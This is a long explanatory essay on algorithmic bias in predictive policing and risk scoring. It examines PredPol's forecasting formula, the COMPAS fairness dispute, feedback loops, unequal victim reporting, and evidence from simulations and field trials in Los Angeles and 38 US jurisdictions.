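It is easy to collect evidence that a system burdens one race more, but hard to interpret it. Reporters can count who lives in the boxes a system marks for patrol, as The Markup did, but they can't tell from the count alone whether the boxes reflect crime or prejudice, or whether residents gain more from the patrols than they lose. Designers can nearly always reduce the disparity if they accept some loss of accuracy, as PredPol would have with an adjustment it never used.

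Some abolitionists argue that the police are a racist institution, so any tool they use is racist too. This argument depends on evidence about stops, arrests, use of force and complaints, so no change to the software could refute it or fix the problem. The view is consistent, but it applies equally to police radios and patrol cars. To justify a ban on AI in particular, abolitionists need a further claim, for example that AI lets a racist police force watch more people or makes police decisions harder to challenge. Those claims are plausible, and researchers can test them.

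Only the claim about the institution describes a fault that redesigning the technology could not fix at all. The inherent-racism narrative therefore depends on that claim, but the figures campaigners quote usually concern skewed data or unequal results, which a reformist would propose to fix.

### Meanings of "neutral"

PredPol relied on the claim that its software ignored race. An inspector can check whether this is true, but even if it is, it establishes very little about whether the software is neutral. In *Algorithms, policing, and race*, Ugwudike calls the belief that removing race removes racial bias the "bias elimination fallacy". She also describes a "scientific neutrality fallacy", the belief that anything expressed in numbers must be objective.

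Ignoring a characteristic such as sex can make a system less fair. American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that among people rated high risk in one Florida county, 61.2 percent of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5 percent of the women. A judge who interpreted the score the same way for both would have been too harsh on the women. The company that made COMPAS sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

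A more modest and more useful claim is that software is better than the people it replaces. This can be true even if the program is biased, as long as officers working from memory are worse. Testing it would require comparing the two on the same streets or the same cases, and if the software did worse, a better design might still do better. Police software seldom replaces officers, however, so the comparison should be between officers with the forecast and officers without it. It should also account for scale, since a prejudiced sergeant affects one district while a biased program can affect every patrol in the city, though a single audit can also find the program's fault everywhere it is used.

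### Can a tool have a purpose of its own?

Many people who call police AI neutral mean something more philosophical. They say a knife can peel an orange or kill someone, and nobody blames the knife. Most philosophers of technology now reject this view as a general account of tools. Heyndels (2023) found few explicit defences of it and named one clear exception, Joseph Pitt's "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014).

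Pitt thought that every design decision involves values. But he understood values as what motivates people to act, and an object has no motives. He also argued that nobody could find the values by inspecting the object. No line in the drawings of a bridge would be the value, and to learn why the bridge was low, a person would have to ask about the people who built it.

He chose a bridge because of Langdon Winner, a political theorist whose essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) made low bridges famous. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building, had the overpasses on Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, making it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often depended on buses, to reach the public beach. Historians have disputed the story. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone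 intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine to pick tomatoes cheaply, but only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

Winner also made the bolder claim that a few technologies require a particular kind of political order, whoever owns them. The atom bomb was his clearest case, because a society that has one must keep it under a strict chain of command.

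These arguments lead to different conclusions about a map that marks twenty boxes for tonight's burglary patrol. On Pitt's view, the map has no aims of its own, and a sergeant can use it to search teenagers or to advise residents about their locks. But someone had already decided that the map would forecast burglary and not, say, wage theft, and no amount of training will help a sergeant find a dishonest employer on it. Pitt could accept this, because the decision reflects the values of the person who made it. His argument therefore supports the neutral-tool narrative less than it first seems to, since people who use that narrative blame data, users or rules, while his argument leaves designers open to blame as well.

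Winner's example of the harvester shows how the map could burden Black neighbourhoods without anyone intending it. The comparison with the bomb is much less convincing, because the map would be racist in that sense only if no community could use it without subordinating one race to another. A council could use the same twenty boxes to decide where to repair street lights, so if racism is inherent in the police's use of the map, it comes from the police.

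In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains the philosopher David Morrow's argument that a tool can fail to be neutral because it makes some options easier or harder for people to take. This argument avoids the question of whether values are "in" an object. A crime map makes it easier to choose where to send a patrol and to defend that choice afterwards, but it does much less to help a commander who wants to send nobody. The sergeant is still responsible, but the map has made one course of action easier than the others, and Pitt's point about motives does not affect this.

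People often quote a line from the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg as a compromise: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." In *Technology and History*, Kranzberg (1986) meant that inventions often have consequences far beyond their purpose, and that the same invention can have different results in different places. His example was the insecticide DDT. Industrialised countries banned it because it damaged the food chain and they could afford alternatives. India kept it, and Kranzberg cited World Health Organization figures that it had cut malaria there from 100 million cases a year to 15,000. A fellow historian, Lynn White Jr., had said that a device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter", to which Kranzberg answered that "an open door is an invitation".

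Eric Schatzberg, in Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), complained that Kranzberg's explanation of his first law amounts to little more than the idea of unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as a claim that technology, as a human activity, is full of human values both good and evil. Kranzberg's own version is more useful for understanding crime maps. It implies that a successful trial in one police force is weak evidence of how a map will work in another, just as Sweden's ban on DDT would have been a poor guide to malaria policy in India. A map marks areas to patrol, but the effects depend a good deal on who patrols them.

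Benjamin is more concerned with how the map looks to the people who use it. She describes "the allure of objectivity without public accountability," in which officials let software make decisions that voters ought to control. Her example is a 2016 beauty contest judged by software. About 6,000 people from some 100 countries sent in photographs, and nearly all of the 44 winners were white. The bias was obvious because the result was absurd, but a similar skew in a map of shaded squares could go unnoticed for years because the map looks reasonable. Experiments would have to test whether officers and judges really trust a map more than a colleague's hunch. Benjamin writes that machines are likely to become more racist as they learn to think more like people, but that this is "not inevitable" if designers take seriously how racism shapes their work.

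### The COMPAS dispute

The remaining claim is that a neutral program makes mistakes equally often for every race. The best-known attempt to check it ended with both sides quoting correct figures, though it sounds like the easiest claim to check. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, a report on COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. COMPAS is used more by courts than by police, but like person-based prediction it scores individuals.

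The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and looked up which defendants were arrested again within two years. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored above 4. The software made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving low scores to 48 percent of those who were arrested again, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants who were arrested again.

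Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It argued that the test should be whether a high score was equally reliable for both races, which statisticians call predictive parity. ProPublica's own tables show that COMPAS roughly met this standard, since 63 percent of the Black defendants it flagged were arrested again, compared with 59 percent of the white defendants it flagged.

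ProPublica looked at people who did not reoffend and calculated what share of them COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe looked at people COMPAS had flagged and calculated what share of them reoffended. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend will care most about ProPublica's figure, because it measures the risk of being wrongly flagged, but a judge deciding how much weight to give a score needs Northpointe's.

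Critics found faults in ProPublica's work, but those faults do not account for the gap. Some thought its cut-off was too low, but the gap remained at a higher one. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found an error in how the reporters built their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error affects the reliability figures that supported Northpointe, but it barely changes the rate of false accusations. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later offending. That result does not settle the matter, because the other questionnaire answers may contain information about risk, race or both.

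### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why the two measures disagreed. In an invented example, a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. The tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group will reoffend.

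| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People it wrongly flags | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 40% | 10% |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are correct equally often, yet a person in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there, and because the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, it also makes more wrong flags there. Those wrong flags are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend, 500 in group A compared with 800 in group B.

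Chouldechova put the relationship in one equation:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − r) ÷ r × s

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, r is the share of flags that are right, and s is the share of reoffenders that the tool flags. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 percent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10 percent, for group B. If r and s are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless every flag is right.

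A designer could instead aim for equal rates of false accusation. To wrongly flag only 10 percent of the innocent people in group A and still find 300 reoffenders, the tool would have to be right in 300 of 350 flags, or 86 percent. Its flags in group B would still be right only 60 percent of the time. A flag would be much stronger evidence against someone in group A, and a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on group B. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, among others, reached similar results at about the same time.

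In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable as long as the scores were equally reliable, but the equation does not fix its size. COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended and 52 percent of the white ones. If it had flagged 72 percent of both, with its reliability unchanged, it would have wrongly flagged about 32 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend instead of 23 percent, and the racial gap in wrongful flags would have been smaller.

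A gap of this kind does not show that a tool is inherently racist, because the same arithmetic applies to any two groups that reoffend at different rates, such as young and old people, and to judges who decide without software. But whatever caused the gap, it harms innocent people in group A, and how seriously depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova showed that unequal error rates produce disparate impact when a high score brings a harsher penalty, and pointed out that some agencies use scores to decide who gets help. Similarly, extra patrols in a box marked on a map may protect the people there or lead to more of them being searched.

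The result is at least as much of a problem for the neutral-tool narrative. Nobody in the example entered bad data, misused the tool or broke a rule, yet the burden is still unequal. Someone has to decide whether flags should be equally reliable for both groups or innocent people in both groups should be equally likely to be flagged. A program cannot make that decision impartially, because either choice disadvantages one of the groups. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

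Both measures also assume that the count of reoffenders is correct. ProPublica, following Northpointe's guidance, used new arrests to measure reoffending, a practice Amnesty objects to. If police arrest people in group A for conduct that they overlook in group B, part of the difference between 500 and 200 comes from police attention. Comparing the flags with the arrests will not reveal this, because if COMPAS flagged someone and police later arrested that person without good cause, ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures both count the arrest as a correct prediction.

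## How can a program that never sees race treat races differently?

Forecasts of where crime will happen depend on police records, as the COMPAS figures did. PredPol's software left out race, but police who follow its forecasts can still patrol one race far more than another.

### PredPol's formula

Few companies that sell crime forecasts have published their method, but PredPol's founders did. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, print the formula as:

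λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tₙⁱ)), summed over every tₙⁱ earlier than t

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | One cell of a grid that covers the city |
| t | The time the forecast is for |
| λₙ(t) | The rate of crime the software expects in cell n at that time |
| μₙ | The cell's baseline, or the rate expected there when nothing has happened recently |
| tₙⁱ | The time of an earlier recorded crime in the cell, where i numbers the crimes |
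| Σ | Add up the boosts from all those earlier crimes |
| θ | How many further crimes each crime sets off, on average |
| ω | How fast a crime's boost fades (a larger ω means a faster fade) |
| e | A constant, about 2.718, used to describe steady decay |

As an invented example, suppose a cell has a baseline of 0.1 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary there adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, so the expected rate rises to 0.12. Ten days later the boost has shrunk to about 0.007. Each day police give extra attention to the cells with the highest rates.

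The formula does not include race. It also does not measure crime directly, because the software can count only the crimes that reached police records.

### Neighbourhood as a proxy

In a segregated city, a map cell is a proxy for race, just as a postcode is. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that Baltimore's neighbourhoods, for example, remain largely segregated. If the software predicts a high crime rate for a cell where nearly everyone is Black, Black residents get the extra patrols, although nobody entered their race.

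A designer cannot remove this proxy, because a crime map without places would be useless. A bank, by contrast, could delete postcodes from a program that scores loan applicants and still score them. Officers may add to the effect. Brantingham and his co-authors acknowledge a concern that an officer who knows a street is in a marked box may become more suspicious of the people on it, especially if they belong to a minority.

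The extra patrols may still be fair if that cell really has more burglaries, and much therefore depends on whether the records reflect crime accurately.

### Records of where police looked

Police records are a poor guide to drug offences because officers mostly find them by searching. Kristian Lum and William Isaac measured the effect in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They estimated drug use without police data by applying answers from a national health survey to a simulated population with Oakland's demographic make-up. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But in police records for 2010, West Oakland and the streets around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

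Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts "future policing, not future crime". *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, also points out that Oakland's police would have learned nothing new about drug use from the forecasts, which would have sent them back to communities they were already over-policing.

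The estimate assumes that people commit drug offences near their homes. Lum defended this assumption by citing research that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and by noting that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. The estimate also relies on a national survey, which may miss local differences, but the survey's error for Oakland would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold gap.

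Police records can also be false. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) uses the term "dirty data" for records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including statistics that officers manipulated and arrests of people on whom officers had planted evidence. The paper identifies 13 American jurisdictions that had used predictive policing and had also been under government investigation or court supervision, or had engaged in illegal policing. In nine of them, the software appeared to have used records from the period of unlawful policing. In Chicago, those records went directly into the city's own system.

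This is good evidence that the software was exposed to bad records, but weaker evidence about how much they changed its forecasts. Police and vendors disclosed so little that the researchers often had to infer which records a system used. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which Brantingham tried to measure the effect of bad records by removing between 2 and 20 percent of crimes from a dataset, as if officers had wrongly downgraded them. Only substantial removals noticeably changed the model's settings. Adding false crimes had a noticeable effect at 10 percent. So a few bad reports may matter little, but a department that routinely falsified them could distort its own forecasts.

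### Feedback loops

Once police act on a forecast, their patrols produce some of the records for the next one. In an invented city, two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime. By chance, police hold 11 records from East and 10 from West. Every day for ten days, the software marks the district with more records, officers patrol only there, and they find five crimes. If patrols are the only source of records, East gains 50 and West gains none, so the count after ten days is 61 to 10. The districts still have the same amount of crime, but a police chief who read the map would think East had about six times as much. The forecasts would also look perfect, because officers recorded every new crime in the district the software had marked.

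*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically that the problem can arise even when police divide their time between areas, as real police do. It models one officer and two areas using an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. An area with more balls gets more visits, which lead to more balls of its colour being added.

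When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits depends on the starting balls and on luck, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike. A small difference in crime makes the result more extreme. If a visit uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second, although that area should get about 52 percent of the visits in proportion to its crime.

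Simulations with PredPol's algorithm also suggest that feedback from police patrols can reinforce its forecasts. Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them, added those crimes to the records and ran the forecasts again. The algorithm gave steadily higher odds that most crime was in the places it had already marked. Semsar and colleagues report that in 2022 Chapman and others scattered invented crimes at random across a map, and clear hot spots formed within 48 simulated days. No hot spots formed when they removed the feedback.

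Ensign and colleagues also proposed correcting the software by discarding records in proportion to police attention. If officers go to one of two areas 90 percent of the time, they should expect to find nine times as many crimes there even if the areas are identical. The software should therefore ignore 90 percent of the crimes officers discover in that area and 10 percent of those in the other. The researchers tested this with drug-use estimates for the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents. The busier region should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. Without the correction it ended up with all of them, and with the correction its share settled around that figure.

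A designer could make this repair without knowing anyone's race. But it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the researchers warned that it might fail if they do not. An officer who searches teenagers in one district and ignores them in another would break that assumption.

### Reported crimes instead of drug arrests

PredPol founder Brantingham and his colleagues had a good reply to much of this, writing that most place-based tools use crimes that the public reports, such as robbery, burglary and assault, not arrests. PredPol said it also left out drug offences and traffic citations. The Markup reported that HunchLab, a rival product, left out drug offences and prostitution because those records depend heavily on whom police choose to target. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*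 (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6 percent.

The source of the records makes a big difference in the invented city. Suppose that victims in each district report five crimes a day, wherever the officers are. After ten days the count is 61 to 60, and East's lead is still one record.

Most departments record both crimes that residents report and crimes that police discover, and the urn model covers that case too. With the same crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, and equal weight for both kinds of record, the equation in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives the second area about 54 percent of visits. That is close to the 52 percent its crime would justify, so the feedback loop almost disappears. In their simulations, however, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with a large number of reported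 crimes.

Patrols may also prevent crime, which is their official purpose. If officers in the invented city deter two of the five daily crimes wherever they patrol, the marked district soon has fewer records than the other. The officers then switch districts every day, and this feedback keeps the counts nearly level, at 51 to 50 after ten days.

The Oakland result therefore does not transfer directly to PredPol as police used it. The Markup noted in 2021 that the study had not used real predictions. A commentary archived by the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on AI harms, complained that critics were linking real fears about racially unfair policing to uses of the software that did not exist. The confusion has continued. For their 2026 workshop on police AI, Jorgensen and colleagues listed feedback loops as a risk of hotspot maps and described arrests as the usual input. PredPol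 said it did not use arrests.

Lum responded in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were very similar to the data PredPol used and included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. She was right about the format of the data, but this does not answer the objection, because drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police. She had a good reason for choosing drug offences, since the health survey offered an independent check on the police.

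Her better argument is that any records capturing crime more fully in some places than in others will skew a forecast, whether officers or residents caused the difference. She wrote that anyone who believes crime reports would solve the problem must also believe that the reports represent all crime.

### Unequal reporting by victims

Victims do not report every crime to the police. In 2018, according to the US National Crime Victimization Survey, victims or others reported 63 percent of robberies but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. Underreporting would matter less for a map of patrols if reporting rates were the same everywhere. In the invented city, suppose that victims in West report only three of their five daily crimes. After ten days the count is 61 in East and 40 in West, so East seems to have about 50 percent more crime. If the victims who report less live in East instead,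 the count is 41 in East and 60 in West, and the patrols move to West. In both cases the district whose victims report less loses patrols that it needs as much as the other does.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova tested this with figures from Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). The city's chamber of commerce had asked about 10,000 people in 19 districts whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had done so ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in others. The researchers simulated six years of crime, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. The model used no arrest data, and its forecasts did not affect later records. Each day it marked 50 kilometre-wide squares on the map, and the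 researchers compared them with the 50 squares where simulated crime was actually highest.

In the district of Usaquén, where only 13 percent of victims had reported, the model marked about a fifth as many squares as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28 percent had reported, it marked 26 percent too many. A square in a third district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed on average 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would mark it. A simple moving average of past crimes made much the same errors, so the cause was the data rather than PredPol's particular formula.

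The errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, but victims also reported less than average in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums. The survey did not record race, so the study could not test whether such forecasts treat races differently in Bogotá. A news article about victims' reports, listed as Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist*, was nonetheless headlined "Predictive Policing Is Still Racist—Whatever Data It Uses". Victims' reports can produce an unfair map, but the people it disadvantages might be of any race.

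The American research that Akpinar and colleagues review is also mixed. In one study, people reported 44 percent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. But after news broke in Milwaukee that police had violently attacked an unarmed Black man, residents became far less likely to report crimes, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, which would then have looked safer on a crime map.

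Skewed drug records lead to too many patrols and unreported burglaries lead to too few, so the same Black neighbourhood could have officers searching its young men for drugs but few looking for burglars. People who call police AI racist usually stress the excess patrols, while PredPol's defence of its patrols as protective concerns the shortage.

Police can also distort victims' reports, because officers record them. Richardson and colleagues raised this objection to PredPol's reliance on what it called victim data. In a survey of retired New York police commanders, more than a hundred said that pressure to cut crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the statistics. Later accounts described precinct commanders who went to crime scenes and persuaded victims not to file complaints. A forecast that uses no arrest data could still reflect that distortion.

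Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by the district's reporting rate. This gave most districts about the right number of marked squares but often marked the wrong ones, because a district-wide rate cannot show which streets the missing crimes came from. A full correction would need separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a more modest check, which compares an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern could show an auditor where to look, but the paper warns that it does not measure how much crime is missing or prove what caused the difference.

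### Fairer patrols and less accurate forecasts

A designer who cannot fix the records can still adjust the forecasts. PredPol's founders and their colleagues tried this in Indianapolis in the 2018 study *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, but the company never adopted the adjustment. Mohler, Raje and colleagues trained two models on the city's 2012 records of aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, then tested them on 2013 data. Each model marked 50 cells a day.

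The researchers designed the first model only to fit the records. Under its forecasts, Hispanic residents received two to four times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. Four times as much is 300 percent more, so accounts that put the gap at up to 400 percent more overstated it. The researchers called this model "neutral", but it did take race into account, because its baseline for each cell used the number of residents of each racial group. PredPol's published formula has no such term, so the gap under PredPol might have been larger or smaller.

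The second model included a penalty that grew with the gap between the groups' patrol levels. Patrols per person were nearly equal for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more than white residents. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of crimes that fell in the marked cells, adjusted for area so that random guessing would score 1. The first model scored 30 to 250 percent higher than the fairer one, which still scored between about 6 and 15.

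That loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, because the test compared the forecasts with police records that might themselves be skewed. If officers had over-recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods, some of the loss came only from matching those skewed records less closely. If Black residents really were victims more often, equal patrols would take protection away from them, as PredPol's chief executive argued. Mohler and colleagues set out both possibilities and did not claim to know which applied in Indianapolis. Equal patrol per person also differs from the goal Ensign and colleagues chose, which was patrol in proportion to crime.

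The loss of accuracy may depend on how a designer pursues fairness. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) compared original and adjusted models and found almost no difference in their scores, which were both about 0.75 for gunfire. Forcing patrol levels to be equal, as in Indianapolis, is likely to reduce accuracy more wherever recorded crime is very uneven.

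### Are ordinary crime maps any better?

Most of these studies compare a forecast with an ideal, but a police department that stops using PredPol will probably go back to a hotspot map, which shows where recorded crimes have been densest. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with a hotspot map in 2026, and their results complicate the Oakland story. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore from January 2019, using the city's real crime records. They varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether the software learned only from crimes that officers detected or also from residents' reports. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times.

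PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings, and the smallest racial gap after adjusting for recorded crime in six. Predictions were no less accurate in settings with smaller racial gaps, so the trade-off between accuracy and racial equality in Indianapolis may not be a general rule. But PredPol's bias grew faster on most measures. Police became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under a map of the past month's crimes, and in three under a map that used a longer history. PredPol might lose its advantage over several years.

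The racial direction of the bias changed with the data. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when they used all crimes, the patrols drifted in most settings towards white neighbourhoods, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. These results do not contradict the finding about drug records in Oakland, but they weaken any claim that a feedback loop always works against Black residents.

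The simulation made generous assumptions. It treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as the only crimes that had happened, although Richardson and colleagues had used the city as an example of police falsifying reports. It gave every neighbourhood the same chance of reporting a crime, which ruled out the problem found in Bogotá. Its patrols never prevented a crime, and only a trial with real officers can show how often patrols do.

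## What happened when police used crime predictions?

Police in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh have used crime forecasts to direct patrols in controlled trials. Unlike the simulations, these trials involved real officers, so researchers did not have to assume how police would act on a forecast. The trials differ in what they compared the forecasts with and in who stood to gain from the result.

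### The Los Angeles trial

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues tested PredPol's method in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst in every division marked the blocks where burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle seemed most likely, usually 20 for each shift. The software produced a map in the same format, and a random draw decided which map officers received. Neither the officers nor their commanders could tell the maps apart. Officers visited the marked blocks when they had time and decided for themselves what to do there.

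While officers were patrolling, 4.2 percent of the target crimes took place in the software's boxes and 2.2 percent in the analysts', although the boxes never covered more than about 1.3 percent of a division. The software also did better in a separate test in Kent, England, where police did not act on either map. In one division there, 9.8 percent of crimes fell in the software's boxes and 6.8 percent in the analyst's.

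The effect on crime is harder to establish. The researchers estimated that patrols using the software's maps cut crime by 7.4 percent, or 4.3 crimes a week out of about 58, and that patrols using the analysts' maps cut it by 3.5 percent. Both estimates come from a model that relates the minutes officers spent in the boxes to the number of crimes in the division that day. Each compares crime with what the model predicts would have happened without those patrols, not with crime under the other map. Only the 7.4 percent fall was statistically significant, but that does not mean the difference between the two falls was. Brantingham and colleagues accept that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the software's maps worked better.

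Another weakness of the model is that the researchers randomised which map officers used each day, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Officers have less free time to visit boxes on days with many burglaries, so high crime may reduce patrols just as patrols may reduce crime. Comparing crime counts between days with software maps and days with analyst maps avoids this problem. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on its 62 days with software maps and 347 on its 62 days with analyst maps. North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with software maps and 8.9 with analyst maps. These counts do not show a benefit from the software, but crime varied so much from day to day that they cannot rule out a modest one.

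The paper discloses that Mohler and Brantingham had founded PredPol and that three of their co-authors sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces that hosted the tests. The paper projected that Los Angeles would save about $17 million a year by using the software and $8 million by using the analysts' maps. Both figures assume that the alternative is no patrols in the boxes, so the software's projected advantage over the maps is about $9 million. The trial was still randomized, but the team's ties to PredPol and the police are a good reason to want another team to repeat it.

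### Arrests in Los Angeles

Brantingham and Mohler, with the sociologist Matthew Valasik, later studied arrests in the same trial. Black, Latino and white people each made up about the same share of arrests on software days as on analyst days, with no statistically significant difference. Total arrests in each division were about the same on both kinds of day, or slightly lower on software days.

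Police made about twice as many arrests inside the marked boxes when the software had chosen them as when an analyst had. But more crime also happened in the software's boxes. In the Southwest division, police made 10.7 arrests for every 100 crimes in the software's boxes and 10.3 in the analyst's. In Foothill, they made 8.5 in the software's boxes and 14.9 in the analyst's. The software seems to have moved arrests towards the marked blocks without increasing the total number of arrests.

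The researchers acknowledged two important limits. First, the study counted only arrests, which made up about 1.6 percent of the roughly 1.5 million contacts Los Angeles officers had with the public each year. Officers could therefore have stopped and searched many more people in the boxes without changing the figures. The researchers thought this improbable, because more stops would normally lead to more arrests, but they did not have the data to rule it out. Second, they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. If officers arrested Black people too readily whichever map they used, the results would look the same.

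The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that PredPol's maps made arrests more racially skewed than an analyst's maps did, but it is not evidence that arrests in Los Angeles were fair.

The software sent officers back to the same blocks much more often than the analyst did, which could matter to residents even if arrests stayed the same. In Southwest, 97 percent of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62 percent were still there after 30 days. The analyst, who moved boxes to follow recent crimes, repeated only 27 percent the next day and 3 percent after 30 days. People living on the blocks the software repeated may have felt protected or watched, depending on what the officers did there, which the trial did not record.

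### Predictions in 38 places

PredPol's ordinary customers did not run experiments, so for years outsiders knew little about where its software predicted crime. Then Gizmodo found the company's predictions on an unprotected storage server, through links on the Los Angeles police website. The Markup compared 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, with census data on nearby residents. Neither news organisation had a stake in the software. The method's reviewers included Lum and Isaac, who had run the Oakland simulation, and the police-science advocate David Weisburd.

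In 32 of the 38 places, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 27, they had a higher share of households earning less than $45,000. White residents were over-represented in the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions in 28 places. One neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in less than two years, or about 19 a day. PredPol said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeated predictions.

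The reporters could not check whether the predicted crimes had happened. Their analysis shows who lived near the prediction boxes, but they could not use it to test the company's reply that the software only reflected reported crime. In some places the boxes fell on shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas.

The data settle one point in the dispute over Oakland. Some police departments did use the software to forecast drug crime, as Lum and Isaac had in their simulation, although the company advised against it. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. MacDonald responded that police agencies make their own decisions about how to use the software, which is a clear statement of the neutral-tool narrative.

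The reporters also obtained arrest records from 11 departments. In all 11, police made more arrests per resident in the neighbourhoods the software marked most often than in the jurisdiction as a whole. But arrests in a marked area were no more frequent on days when the software predicted a crime there than on other days.

These findings can both be true because one is about where the boxes fall and the other is about whether a box changes what police do. If police make many arrests around a housing estate because residents often call them, the software will mark the estate often, and arrests there will be high with or without it. At the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville, PredPol predicted 3,276 assaults over 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence and most of the others for drug possession or outstanding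 warrants.

Officers also ignored many of the boxes. In Plainfield, New Jersey, they responded to fewer than 2 percent of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the predictions on to individual officers. A more hopeful explanation is PredPol's claim that patrols deter crime and so leave police with fewer people to arrest. The arrest records cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they do not include every stop that ended without an arrest.

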